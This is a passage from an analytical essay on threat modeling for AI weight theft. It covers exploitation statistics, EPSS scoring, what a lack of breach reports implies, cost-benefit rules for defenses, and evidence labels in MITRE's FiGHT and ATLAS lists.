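Other organizations report quite different shares of known weaknesses being exploited. Google's threat intelligence group reports the lowest, cited in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) gives a higher share from the security company VulnCheck. The highest shares are in Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* and Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*.

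| Count | Exploited flaws | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, January to August 2026 | 141 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | 0.23% |
| KEV catalog, May 2026 | 1,590 | About 318,000 published CVEs | 0.5% |
| VulnCheck, January to November 2026 | 1,363 added to its list | About 100,000 CVEs published in 2026 | 1.4% |
| Empirical Security, version 4 of EPSS | About 12,000 in a month | About 239,000 CVEs with a severity score | About 5% |
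| Cyentia | All with any recorded exploitation | All published CVEs | About 6% |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from what each organization accepts as exploitation. CISA judges the evidence for each flaw, whereas Empirical Security's figure includes automatic detections on individual computers. The organizations also have different sensors. GCVE's *KEV catalogs* shows 1,307 exploited flaws from the Shadowserver Foundation's honeypots and 2,804 from Previdian, another tracker.

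Many of the year's flaws had also had little time to be exploited, since VulnCheck found that the median delay between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's 1.4 percent also seems to mix years, since some flaws added to a list in 2026 are older. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the KEV catalog up to November 27, of which 231 had 2026 CVE numbers. Those 231 are about 0.2 percent of the flaws published that year, close to Google's share.

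The number of published flaws is a poor measure of how many weaknesses exist. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the number rose from 48,150 in all of 2025 to about 100,000 by mid-November 2026, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Changes in reporting habits also affect the count. Epoch AI (2026) notes that after Linux gained the right to issue CVE numbers in February 2024, it began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks exploitation, therefore shows the numbers of published and exploited flaws side by side but does not divide one by the other.

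That refusal makes sense for trends, since a falling share may only mean that researchers are finding more flaws that nobody wanted to exploit. Dividing exploited flaws by published ones still gives a useful rough estimate. Even by Cyentia's figure, about 94 percent of published flaws have no recorded exploitation.

### Concentration in a few techniques

Intruders also use some techniques far more than others. The Sightings Ecosystem, a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, collects detections of ATT&CK techniques, or "sightings", from real networks. The project's *Key Results* covers more than 1.6 million sightings from August 2021 to September 2023. Fifteen techniques made up 82 percent of them, down from 90 percent in an earlier, smaller set. The most common was running commands through a built-in interpreter such as PowerShell, and process injection ranked eighth.

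A team can use this ranking to decide what to detect first. It is weaker evidence for leaving hypothesized attacks off a list. The contributors labeled their data with ATT&CK techniques, nearly all of which should already have been used in a real attack, so the sightings can't show how often intruders use a method that has no ATT&CK label.

The contributors saw 173 of ATT&CK's 201 main techniques at least once. The other 28 never appeared in the 1.6 million sightings, although MITRE had presumably listed most of them because somebody reported an attack. Even a data set this large can therefore miss methods that real intruders use.

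The ranking is also less precise than the number of sightings suggests. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that there may be many false positives, because machines generated most of the events and nobody checked them by hand. Analysts may also record the same intrusion differently. If an intruder logs in with a stolen account and runs PowerShell, one analyst may record the account and another the PowerShell. Scheduled tasks, which make a computer run a program at a set time, ranked first in the earlier report and then fell out of the top 15. Intruders may have changed their habits, but the center says such shifts may instead reflect changes in what defenders can detect.

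Raw sightings avoid the preference for new and interesting stories that MITRE worried about in published reports. They still have another bias MITRE listed, because each organization can see only certain techniques. In Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, companies that manage clients' security or respond to incidents reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automatic data or public information. In that study, 36 percent of ATT&CK's techniques appeared in none of the 22 sources.

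### EPSS: a probability for each flaw

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives every published CVE a probability, from 0 to 1, that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that the scores are recalculated daily, using information such as the product's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, online mentions and any public exploit code. By contrast, ATT&CK either lists a technique or doesn't, as the KEV catalog does with flaws, and RAND's scores for attack vectors stay the same until RAND revises them.

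Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues proposed the original version in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019). It estimated the chance that a vulnerability would be exploited within a year of disclosure, used only 16 variables and ran in a spreadsheet. Later versions use machine learning. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that version 3 was trained on 6.4 million observed exploitation attempts.

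Public exploit code is one of the factors that can change a flaw's EPSS score, so EPSS avoids the choice between admitting a proof of concept and ignoring it. The score can fall again if attackers show no interest. An EPSS score is the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw somewhere, whereas a RAND score is an attacker's chance of success. EPSS also doesn't account for a particular company's defenses or the damage an attack would do.

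Empirical Security, the company that develops the model, tests it by choosing a cutoff, flagging every flaw above it and waiting 30 days. If $F$ is the set of flagged flaws and $E$ is the set that attackers exploit in that time, then:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|F \cap E|}{|E|} \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{|F \cap E|}{|F|}$$

High coverage means that few exploited flaws escape, and high efficiency means that little repair work is wasted. A common alternative to EPSS is to fix every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10 under CVSS, the standard severity scale. Empirical Security compared this with version 4 of EPSS, using a cutoff that gave about the same coverage:

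| Rule | Share of flaws flagged | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | About the same | 47% |

For every 10,000 published flaws, a team following the CVSS rule would fix about 5,070, and a team using EPSS would fix about 600. Each team would fix roughly 300 of the flaws that attackers were about to exploit and miss about 100.

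Empirical Security released version 5 of EPSS in June 2026. On a measure where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.025, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Version 5 is much better than guessing but still makes many errors. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that EPSS has known inaccurate values. Of the 1,807 flaws in the KEV catalog at the end of November 2026, 167 had EPSS scores below 1 percent. Some of those scores may be mistakes, and others may belong to flaws that attackers used years ago and have since abandoned.

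A more serious problem is that a test of EPSS can only use detected exploitation. If a state exploits a flaw with a low score without being detected, the test counts the low score as a correct prediction.

### From software flaws to weight theft

The half percent from the KEV catalog can't be used to estimate what share of hypothesized routes to model weights will ever matter, mainly because a CVE is much narrower than an attack vector. A CVE describes a flaw in a particular piece of software, while one RAND vector covers all existing vulnerabilities in machine-learning software and hardware. That whole vector counts as observed once attackers exploit one such flaw, so they can have used at least three quarters of RAND's vectors while ignoring nearly all published flaws.

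Google counted 212 flaws disclosed in 2026 in software that runs AI models for users. If each had a 0.5 percent chance of being exploited, independently of the others, the chance that attackers would exploit at least one is:

$$1 - 0.995^{212} \approx 0.65$$

The real flaws are not independent or equally attractive to attackers, so 65 percent is only an illustration. But a company would be wrong to dismiss the whole category just because attackers rarely use any single flaw.

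A flaw can get a CVE number even if nobody expects an attack, whereas RAND screened its vectors for past use or likelihood. Many of RAND's vectors, such as bribery and armed break-in, have no CVE numbers, so neither the KEV catalog nor EPSS covers them.

Sensors are best at recording attackers who try the same thing against many targets. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's network of decoys recorded attempts against 694 flaws between January and November 2026. A state that wants the weights of one model has no reason to attack a random decoy, and it may use a zero-day, which has no CVE record or EPSS score while it remains secret. Some evidence of state operations does emerge, but late. SC Media's *CISA adds five vulnerabilities to exploited list amid China-linked cyber espionage concerns* (2026)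 reports that in October 2026 CISA listed five flaws with CVE numbers from 2015 to 2023 in connection with spying by China-linked groups. The listing date doesn't show how long the groups had been using them.

Some counts exist for AI software, but they cover thefts other than weight theft. Attackers tried 1,756 times to steal keys for AI services from VulnCheck's decoys, most often keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a key lets a thief use a model at someone else's expense but doesn't provide its weights. Google warns that some flaws in model-serving software could let an attacker extract checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. It tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026 and found that attackers had exploited only a few.

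An AI company can reasonably use EPSS and the KEV catalog to decide which of its software to fix first, but not to decide whether to shield its servers against side channels. EPSS was trained on millions of recorded exploitation attempts, and nobody has a comparable record for the theft of frontier weights.

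## What a lack of reports shows, and when an unseen route deserves a defense

There appears to be no public case of anyone breaking into an AI developer and taking the full weights of a frontier model. Either nobody has done it or somebody has and the public hasn't heard, and a list that includes only observed attacks looks the same in both cases. RAND considers this a serious flaw when the attackers are the best-resourced states.

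### The underreporting argument

RAND argues that only some attacks become publicly known, especially among advanced operations, and that most skilled, persistent groups stay hidden for years. Many of the national-security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An analysis based only on detected operations would therefore underestimate how feasible advanced methods are and how often attackers use them. RAND also expects capable states to have methods that outside experts don't know about, since states have sometimes been years or decades ahead of everyone else.

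Estimates based on cost can err in the same direction. A state that already has a way into the Chrome browser can use it against another target for much less than it cost to get. An analyst who puts that cost at $500,000 might overlook this and conclude that few attackers would spend that much on one target.

The public occasionally learns how many cyber operations it was unaware of. RAND cites a 2013 Washington Post report, based on leaked documents, that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive operations in 2011.

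The reference for "years" is weak support for RAND's claim, mainly because it measures how long a flaw stays secret, not how long an intruder stays hidden. It cites a study of zero-days by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, who found that these flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. An intruder could use a flaw that has been secret for ten years and still get caught within a week. The flaws' lifetimes also varied widely. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter lasted a decade or longer and another quarter less than 18 months. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the data set was small and possibly unusual.

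There is better support for the more modest claim that some groups stay undetected for months or even years. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says Chinese state hackers have done so in critical US networks. It is unclear whether most groups stay hidden that long.

The experts' testimony also concerns operations, while a threat list is about methods, and one public case is enough to list a method. Suppose each operation has a 5 percent chance of becoming public, independently of the others. If states have used a method 50 times, the chance that at least one use has come out is:

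$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

If they have used it only twice, the chance is about 0.10. The secrecy the experts describe would therefore hide few of the methods that states use routinely, but most of those they save for a handful of targets. A state might use one of these saved methods to steal frontier weights.

### What silence does to an estimate

Underreporting is a reason not to assume a route is safe just because nobody has reported its use, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used the route. It applies equally to side channels, tampered accelerators and malware that sends data out through a computer's internal speaker, so counting it as evidence for one would mean counting it as evidence for all of them, including any that don't work.

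A short calculation shows how much silence should change an estimate. Let $p$ be the chance, before considering the lack of reports, that somebody has used a route. Let $d$ be the chance that such use would have become public by now. Imagine 100 routes with $p = 0.3$ and $d = 0.9$. Attackers have used 30 of them, and 27 of those uses have become public. Of the 73 routes with no report, attackers have used three, or about 4 percent. In general, the chance that somebody has used a route, given that nobody has reported it, is:

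$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If $d$ is only 0.1, the same 30 percent falls to just 28 percent. The table also shows a route that seemed unlikely from the start:

| Chance that use becomes public ($d$) | Starting estimate of 30% becomes | Starting estimate of 2% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 1.8% |

The result can never be higher than $p$. Even with perfect secrecy, the estimate stays at $p$, so anyone who thinks states are probably using an unreported route needs other evidence. A laboratory demonstration could raise $p$, as could the use of a similar method on older equipment. An official's testimony that a state has used this particular method would also raise $p$, but a general remark that most state attacks stay secret only lowers $d$.

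Both numbers are judgments, and the formula assumes no false reports. The formula is still useful because it separates two disagreements that people easily confuse. Two experts may disagree about side channels because one thinks the attack is impractical, or because one thinks a successful attack would have become known.

### How likely a theft is to become public

Some routes are much more likely to be discovered than others. In distillation, the attacker sends a huge number of requests to the developer's own service, and the developer has records of them and a commercial reason to complain. Developers did complain, and governments have since done so too. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a September warning from three US agencies that six China-based AI companies had used large-scale distillation against Claude, GPT,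 Gemini and Grok. If nobody had ever reported distillation, that would have been decent evidence that it was rare. An antenna that picks up a chip's emissions sends nothing to the developer, so a lack of reports about side-channel attacks is much weaker evidence that they are rare.

The public learns of a break-in only if the victim notices it and someone discloses it. Fortune (2024) reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details about the company's technologies. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The public learned of it when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. IAPS notes that OpenAI had judged the hacker to be acting alone, and that most AI companies have no duty to report such incidents.

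The accounts of this breach do not mention stolen weights, but the breach shows that an AI developer can know about an intrusion and keep quiet for more than a year. Nobody can determine $d$ from it, because the count would leave out breaches that never reached a newspaper.

IAPS wants AI companies and governments to share information about incidents and near misses. This would make a lack of reports more informative, at least to the people who receive them. If developers had to report every break-in, a year without reports would be better evidence that their defenses were working, although it would still be weak evidence that no intrusion had gone unnoticed.

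### How little a short record excludes

Even with good reporting, a clean record has to be long before it excludes much. Count one developer-year for each year that one developer holds frontier weights. Suppose the chance of a theft in each developer-year is $q$, and each theft becomes public with probability $d$. The chance of $n$ developer-years without a report is then $(1-qd)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for $q$ gives the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate:

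$$q_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{d}$$

If the true rate were any higher, a record this quiet would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring.

As an illustration, six hypothetical developers over five years give $n = 30$. If every theft becomes public, the upper bound is about 9.5 percent a year for each developer. If only one theft in five becomes public, it is about 47.5 percent. If fewer than about one in eleven do, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so the lack of reports doesn't rule out any theft rate.

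An upper bound only limits how high the theft rate could be. We would also expect 30 developer-years without a reported theft if nobody had ever tried to steal weights. Lowering the bound below 1 percent would take about 300 developer-years without a report if every theft became public, or about 1,500 if one in five did. With so few companies building frontier models, a record that long is at least decades away.

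The formula assumes that developer-years are independent and equally risky, but neither is likely to be true. A single operation might reach several developers through a shared supplier, so their records would not be independent. In the extreme case where each year either all six developers suffer a theft or none does, there are only five independent trials, and the bound with full reporting rises from 9.5 to 45 percent. Early models were probably also less attractive to thieves than current ones, and a theft from last year has had little time to become public. A lack of past reports is therefore weaker evidence that the risk in the coming year is low.

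### When a defense is worth its cost

A company can decide whether to defend against a route without knowing whether anyone has used it. A simple rule is to defend when:

$$\text{yearly probability} \times \text{loss} \times \text{share of risk removed} > \text{yearly cost}$$

Here is an example with invented figures. Shielding a server room against leaked emissions costs $10 million a year, including a share of the construction cost. A theft of the weights would cost $1 billion. The shielding removes half the risk of a theft through emissions. The break-even probability is:

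$$\frac{\$10\ \text{million}}{\$1\ \text{billion} \times 0.5} = 0.02$$

The shielding is worth buying if the company thinks a theft by this route has more than a 2 percent chance each year. At 5 percent, the company would spend $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $25 million, but at 0.5 percent the expected loss avoided would be only $2.5 million.

The public record can't show whether the probability is above or below 2 percent. Showing that it is below would take about 150 developer-years without a reported theft if every theft became public, or about 750 if one in five did. But using the upper bound as the probability in the rule would be a mistake. The lack of reports gives every route the same bound, so a company that did this would also pay to defend against the internal speaker. The bound also covers all thefts combined, so 38 routes can't each account for the whole of it.

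The company needs a best estimate for the particular route, based on demonstrations, expert judgment and what attackers have done to similar targets. If its experts' estimates range from 0.1 to 5 percent, the rule could justify either defending the route or leaving it undefended. In that case, the company should probably first spend a smaller sum measuring what its own servers give off.

The result also depends on whose loss counts. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised system, and that a company which spends heavily on security alone falls behind its competitors. If the theft in the example cost society $10 billion in total, the break-even probability would fall to 0.2 percent. At a probability of 1 percent, a government would be right to want shielding that the company, counting only its own losses, would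 be right to refuse. Nevo therefore argues for public money and coordination. That seems reasonable, although he led the research on RAND's 2024 catalog and is hardly a neutral judge of how much its top level matters.

The share of risk removed is probably the easiest figure to get wrong, because thieves can switch routes. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. If copies of the weights sit on ordinary office computers, a thief who can't read the server's emissions will take one of those copies, and the shielding will remove very little of the risk. If shielding removes 5 percent of the risk instead of half, the break-even probability in the example rises from 2 to 20 percent.

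Some measures work against many routes, including ones nobody has thought of. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. This would slow down a thief who got in through phishing, a zero-day or some unknown method, because any of them would still have to move terabytes through the same slow connection. It would do nothing against a thief who carried out a disk. RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits of this kind, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thought ineffective and very disruptive. Even so, a defender who is unsure which unseen route to defend should usually consider such measures before buying protection against just one.

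### Irreversible losses and long lead times

A company can't recall copied weights or make them worthless, as it can a stolen password by changing it. The usual way of learning from incidents therefore works poorly for weight theft. When intruders use a new flaw in office software, the first victims suffer, but then someone publishes a report and thousands of other companies install a fix. Only a few companies hold frontier weights, so the first victim may account for much of the total harm. The loss is limited because a stolen model falls behind as developers release better ones, but any dangerous capabilities it has remain dangerous.

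Waiting for a report is also a problem when the defense takes years to build. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that some of its measures might take years. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and data-center operators, starts with the measures that take longest, including secure buildings and new security features in AI chips. A developer has to ask for such features while the chipmaker is still planning the chip. IAPS likewise finds that building security into a data center from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to get it.

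Suppose that somebody publishes the first confirmed theft by a new route, and that other thieves then copy it, so that an unprotected developer faces a 10 percent chance of theft each year. If the defense takes three years to build, the chance of a theft before it is ready is:

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$$

If the developer has prepared and needs only six months, the chance is about 5 percent. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to prepare in this way so that they can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

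The decision is therefore often whether to prepare a defense that could be used later, which can be worthwhile even when an attack is too unlikely to justify the full defense. Nevo argues that this preparation does not in itself slow AI development, because nobody has to use the tools right away. This is plausible for restrictions on staff, which a company can write now and impose later. It is less convincing for buildings. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, and most of that money would be spent even if nobody ever imposed the stricter rules.

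A developer that shields a building against emissions can't recover the money if that attack route turns out to be impractical. For the most speculative routes, small steps that keep the choice open, such as leaving room for shielded racks or asking a chipmaker for a feature, make more sense than building a full defense.

### The objection to worst-case thinking

Secret attackers, enormous losses and long lead times could together be used to justify almost any defense. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, has long objected to reasoning of this kind. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, describes it as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He finds four faults in it:

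- It considers only what could go wrong, which is half of a comparison of costs and benefits.
- It expects doubters to prove that the nightmare is impossible.
- It can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it society might run short of power and collapse.
- It rewards ignorance, because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine.

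All four can affect planning against weight theft. Someone could use the underreporting argument to demand impossible proof that no state is using a route. Worst-case reasoning can also support either stricter or looser security, since a developer with weak security might lose its model to a rival state, while one with very strict security might work so slowly that the rival overtakes it.

Schneier also worries about focusing too much on vivid details. Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012) reports his complaint that many US homeland-security measures seemed designed to stop specific "movie plots", such as terrorist scuba divers, instead of the broad threat of terrorism. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar case against US military spending, arguing that worst-case claims divert resources from more probable dangers. An AI company could make the same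 mistake by shielding its servers while its employees still reuse passwords.

The objection is right about method, and the cost rule meets much of it by requiring a probability and a price. But Schneier was mainly writing about terrorism, and terrorists want people to hear about their attacks. If scuba divers had attacked a harbor, everyone would know, so the lack of such reports is strong evidence that it hasn't happened. A spy who steals weights wants nobody to know. Schneier quotes Donald Rumsfeld's remark that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as an example of the reasoning he dislikes. The remark is wrong whenever $d$ is above zero, but nearly right for a route with $d = 0.1$.

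### Listing a route without requiring a defense

Compilers can also reply that listing a route creates much less work than requiring a defense against it. An entry takes a few hours to write and a few minutes to read. It may prompt a security team to ask a supplier a question or run a test, and the team can stop there. RAND says its security benchmarks are not a compliance regime and should inform security teams' decisions without replacing them. In its 2026 catalog of algorithmic insights, RAND calls the framework "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive".

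This is a good defense of a permissive list, as long as people read the list the way its compilers intend. But a longer list can distort readers' judgment even if they never spend anything on the extra entries. Schneier on Security's *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (2009) discusses a researcher named Jørgensen's explanation that people assessing a software project's risks tend to think of the severe ones first and the manageable ones later, and give too much weight to whatever they thought of last. The longer they continue, the milder the last risk and the more they underestimate the total. If this also happens with threat lists, a reader who finishes on several far-fetched attacks could come away less worried about phishing.

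The reply is weakest where a list feeds directly into requirements, as RAND's does through its feasibility scores. Side channels have already gone from a catalog entry to a proposed construction requirement. Thiergart and colleagues, who take the idea of SL5 from RAND, call for radio shielding and filtered power around every area that handles protected information, and for shielded racks around the machines that process the weights. They also draw on long-standing US government rules for rooms that hold classified material, so RAND's list is not the only reason for the shielding. Their standard is an early, nonbinding draft, but a company that adopts it will have to pay for shielding against a kind of theft known only from laboratory work.

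## Lists that label each entry by its evidence

A threat list can include attacks that nobody has observed and label them as such. MITRE keeps these attacks out of ATT&CK but includes them in FiGHT, its list of attacks on 5G mobile networks, where it labels each technique by its evidence. In 2025, MITRE began labeling the techniques in ATLAS, its list of attacks on AI systems, in a similar way. The labels let planners consider unobserved attacks without mistaking them for attacks already in use.

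### Why 5G needed theoretical entries

MITRE released the first version of FiGHT in September 2022, when operators were still in the early stages of building stand-alone 5G networks, which run without a 4G core. *MITRE FiGHT* (Radle, Arnoth and colleagues, 2023) explains that little public information existed about attacks on this technology, so MITRE accepted theoretical techniques as well as those from incident reports. *Towards Dynamic Threat Modelling in 5G Core Networks Based on MITRE ATT&CK* (Pell, Panaousis and colleagues, 2021) had already pointed out that ATT&CK depends on observed behavior, so anyone who wanted to use it for 5G would have to identify the techniques in advance.

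The people building 5G networks couldn't wait for incidents before planning their defenses. Amanda Toman, who directed the US Defense Department's 5G office, gave MITRE the example of a smart warehouse, where the department has to decide which protections to pay for when it deploys the network.

Radle and colleagues describe three ways to find a theoretical technique. MITRE's staff can take a technique from ATT&CK and ask whether it would work on 5G equipment, which has a lot in common with ordinary corporate computing. They can search the technical standards for weaknesses. Or they can draw up a model 5G network, pick something an attacker would want from it and work backwards to find a way in.

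One such entry concerns the check that a phone and a base station use to detect altered messages. The standard includes a "null" option, which detects nothing. A base station normally follows the core network's policy on which option to use, but an attacker with a fake base station could ignore the policy, choose the null option and then tamper with the phone's traffic. MITRE labels this attack theoretical. In the copy of the entry kept by MISP, a platform for sharing threat information, all the sources are standards documents. These can show that the attack is consistent with the rules of 5G, but not how many phones would accept an unprotected connection. The attack fails against any phone that refuses.

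### FiGHT's labels

In the notes to its test release, MITRE (2022) wrote that each FiGHT technique was theoretical, a proof of concept or observed, and that only a minority were observed. There appears to be no published total for each label today. CIRCL, Luxembourg's center for responding to computer incidents, hosts an older copy of the data, and 67 entries from CIRCL give a rough picture:

| Label on the entry | Entries | Share |
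|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 35 | 52% |
| Observed in earlier mobile generations and expected in 5G | 17 | 25% |
| Observed in enterprise networks, theoretical in 5G | 15 | 22% |

These are only part of the list, and the proportions may have changed, since MITRE had reached version 3.0.1 by July 2025. But none of the 67 has a plain "observed" or "proof of concept" label. Nearly half have a mixed label, meaning that the method has been used before but its use against 5G is still a prediction.

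The mixed labels are probably the best idea in FiGHT. In its entry on supply-chain compromise, MITRE cites an article about SolarWinds and labels the technique as observed in enterprise networks but theoretical in 5G. An operator who saw only "theoretical" might ignore a method that intruders have used against thousands of companies. If the label were just "observed," the operator might assume that somebody had already used the method against a 5G network.

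### ATLAS and its maturity field

In September 2025, MITRE added a field called "Technique Maturity" to the ATLAS data file. It has three values:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident that targeted an AI-enabled system.

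The two scales divide the evidence in different places:

| Evidence | FiGHT | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | Theoretical | No label |
| Success in a laboratory | Proof of concept | Feasible |
| Success on a realistic system | Proof of concept | Demonstrated |
| Use by a real attacker | Observed | Realized |

ATLAS makes a useful distinction that FiGHT lacks, because an attack on a university test network is much weaker evidence than one on a product that companies use. But ATLAS has no label for an attack that people have only reasoned about. If MITRE applies its definitions strictly, ATLAS is more permissive than ATT&CK but less permissive than FiGHT or the RAND catalog.

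The September 2025 release of ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* lists 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for version 5.4.0. Neither total is broken down by maturity, so it is hard to tell how much of ATLAS is based on real incidents. The current total is probably higher, because MITRE has moved to monthly releases.

In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced in May that users could filter the ATLAS matrix by maturity. They write that this helps users prioritize "emerging versus mature threats". The filter is useful, but the wording is a little unfortunate because it suggests that a feasible attack will eventually be used in practice. Many, such as leaking data through a computer's internal speaker, may never be.

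### Whether EMB3D has a similar scale

EMB3D is MITRE's list of threats to embedded devices, the small computers inside machines such as factory controllers. MITRE bases its entries on attackers' observed behavior, proofs of concept, theoretical research and reports of weaknesses in devices. FiGHT uses much the same range of evidence, but EMB3D also includes known weaknesses that nobody may have tried to exploit.

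EMB3D is a good example of a list with mixed evidence, but it is less clear whether it labels each threat by its kind of evidence. *Securing the Unseen MITRE EMB3D Framework for Embedded Devices*, a guide from the security company Forescout, mentions "maturity tiers" in the framework's white paper, but these could rate the countermeasures instead of the threats.

### Labeling four RAND vectors

RAND doesn't label its attack vectors by evidence, but a reader can try it. The table applies FiGHT's three basic labels to four of them. The label in each row depends on how close the target has to be to a frontier model's weights:

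| RAND vector | Any target | Weights of any model | Full weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | Observed | Theoretical | Theoretical |
| Model distillation | Observed | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Side channels | Observed | Proof of concept | Theoretical |
| Machine-learning supply-chain compromise | Observed | Theoretical | Theoretical |

All four count as observed if an attack on any target is enough. The evidence for side channels is the spying on a cipher machine, and the evidence for the supply chain is the malicious PyTorch package.

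The labels for side channels change twice because the cipher machine contained no AI model and the laboratory experiments recovered weights from small networks, not frontier models.

The label for supply-chain compromise changes because of what the attackers took. The PyTorch package attack hit a highly relevant target, but no attack of this kind is known to have yielded model weights. Tampered AI accelerators, which RAND includes in the same vector, would also be labeled theoretical.

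Distillation doesn't fit the last two columns because it doesn't take any weights. It would be labeled "observed" if the question were whether anyone had used it against a frontier model.

Some of the same evidence would get a different label in ATLAS. Its highest label requires an incident that targeted an AI-enabled system, so the cipher machine wouldn't count, and side channels would drop from observed to feasible. They might qualify as demonstrated if a small Nvidia board running a standard image-recognition network is realistic enough. Distillation would be labeled realized, and the PyTorch attack probably would be too. A phishing attack on a bank wouldn't count, although RAND could reasonably treat it as a warning to an AI company.

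The second column ranks side channels above phishing, although a thief would almost certainly try phishing first. Researchers can publish a paper about reading weights from a chip because it is new and difficult. They would learn little by tricking an employee into handing over a password and then copying a file, so there is no proof of concept to cite. A label based on the exact target therefore partly reflects what researchers find interesting, and a company that ranked its defenses by that column would put them in the wrong order.

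FiGHT's mixed labels avoid most of this problem. Social engineering would be labeled "observed against other targets, expected against model weights". Side channels would be labeled "observed on older equipment, proof of concept on small AI chips, theoretical for frontier models". The second label is long, but it contains what a planner needs to know and would still fit on one line of RAND's catalog.

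### What a label leaves out

The main advantage of labels is that one list can serve readers who need different evidence. Radle and colleagues suggest that FiGHT's theoretical entries are useful for finding gaps in a network's defenses, while people who write detections may get more from techniques backed by a proof of concept or a real attack. Red teams can use the theoretical entries to choose what to test. With separate lists, these readers would have to look in different places, and somebody would have to keep the lists consistent.

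But an attack's evidence label doesn't show how much money or time the attack takes. TEE.fail extracted a signing key cheaply and BarraCUDA recovered weights slowly, yet both are proofs of concept. RAND's feasibility scores capture some of this difference, and a catalog could print a score beside each evidence label. The two should stay separate because experts' confidence in an attack can be high or low whether or not anyone has observed it.

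The quality of the sources also varies within a label. MITRE labels one of the 67 FiGHT entries as observed in earlier mobile generations, although its only two references are academic papers on SIM cards. The entry on radio eavesdropping has the same label and cites research papers, a standard and a general threat report. Part of it describes how somebody could guess which websites a phone visits from the lengths of its encrypted messages. MITRE reasons that this should still work because 5G kept the relevant part of the 4G design. For both entries, "observed" may mean only that researchers had made the attack work, which most readers would call a proof of concept.

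MITRE has also labeled an entry theoretical even though its references describe real attackers. The entry covers a type of denial-of-service attack, which overloads a service so that others can't use it, and cites news reports from 2017 and 2021 about networks of hijacked Android phones. The label may still be correct, since those phones may not have attacked any 5G equipment, but MITRE has a mixed label for cases like this and didn't use it.

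Several entries can depend on the same piece of reasoning. MITRE cites the paper by Pell and colleagues in at least 14 of the 67 entries. The paper compares past attacks on telephone companies with the design of 5G and predicts what attackers could do next. This is a reasonable basis for a theoretical entry, but if the paper is wrong about 5G in some important way, many of the entries that cite it could be wrong too.

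Secret testimony is the hardest evidence to label. If several officials tell RAND that a state has used a method but can't say when or against whom, the evidence is too strong for the label "theoretical" and too weak for "observed". FiGHT can accept behavior that trusted sources report in confidence, and Radle and colleagues say MITRE would work with industry to remove sensitive details. Such a method could therefore be listed beside one from a public investigation. A separate label such as "reported in confidence", similar to the "reported, non-public" grade in MITRE's older method for ATT&CK, would solve most of the problem.

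### Whether readers notice

A label helps only if people take it into account, and there appears to be no published study of how defenders use FiGHT's or ATLAS's labels. Cunningham and Dotter describe the ATLAS filter's purpose but don't report how many people use it. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it is discouraging.

MITRE announced FiGHT as a model of "observed adversary behaviors in telecommunications environments", but according to its own notes on the test release, most of the techniques had not been observed in those environments. A busy security manager could overlook this distinction, as MITRE's publicity office did in its one-sentence summary.

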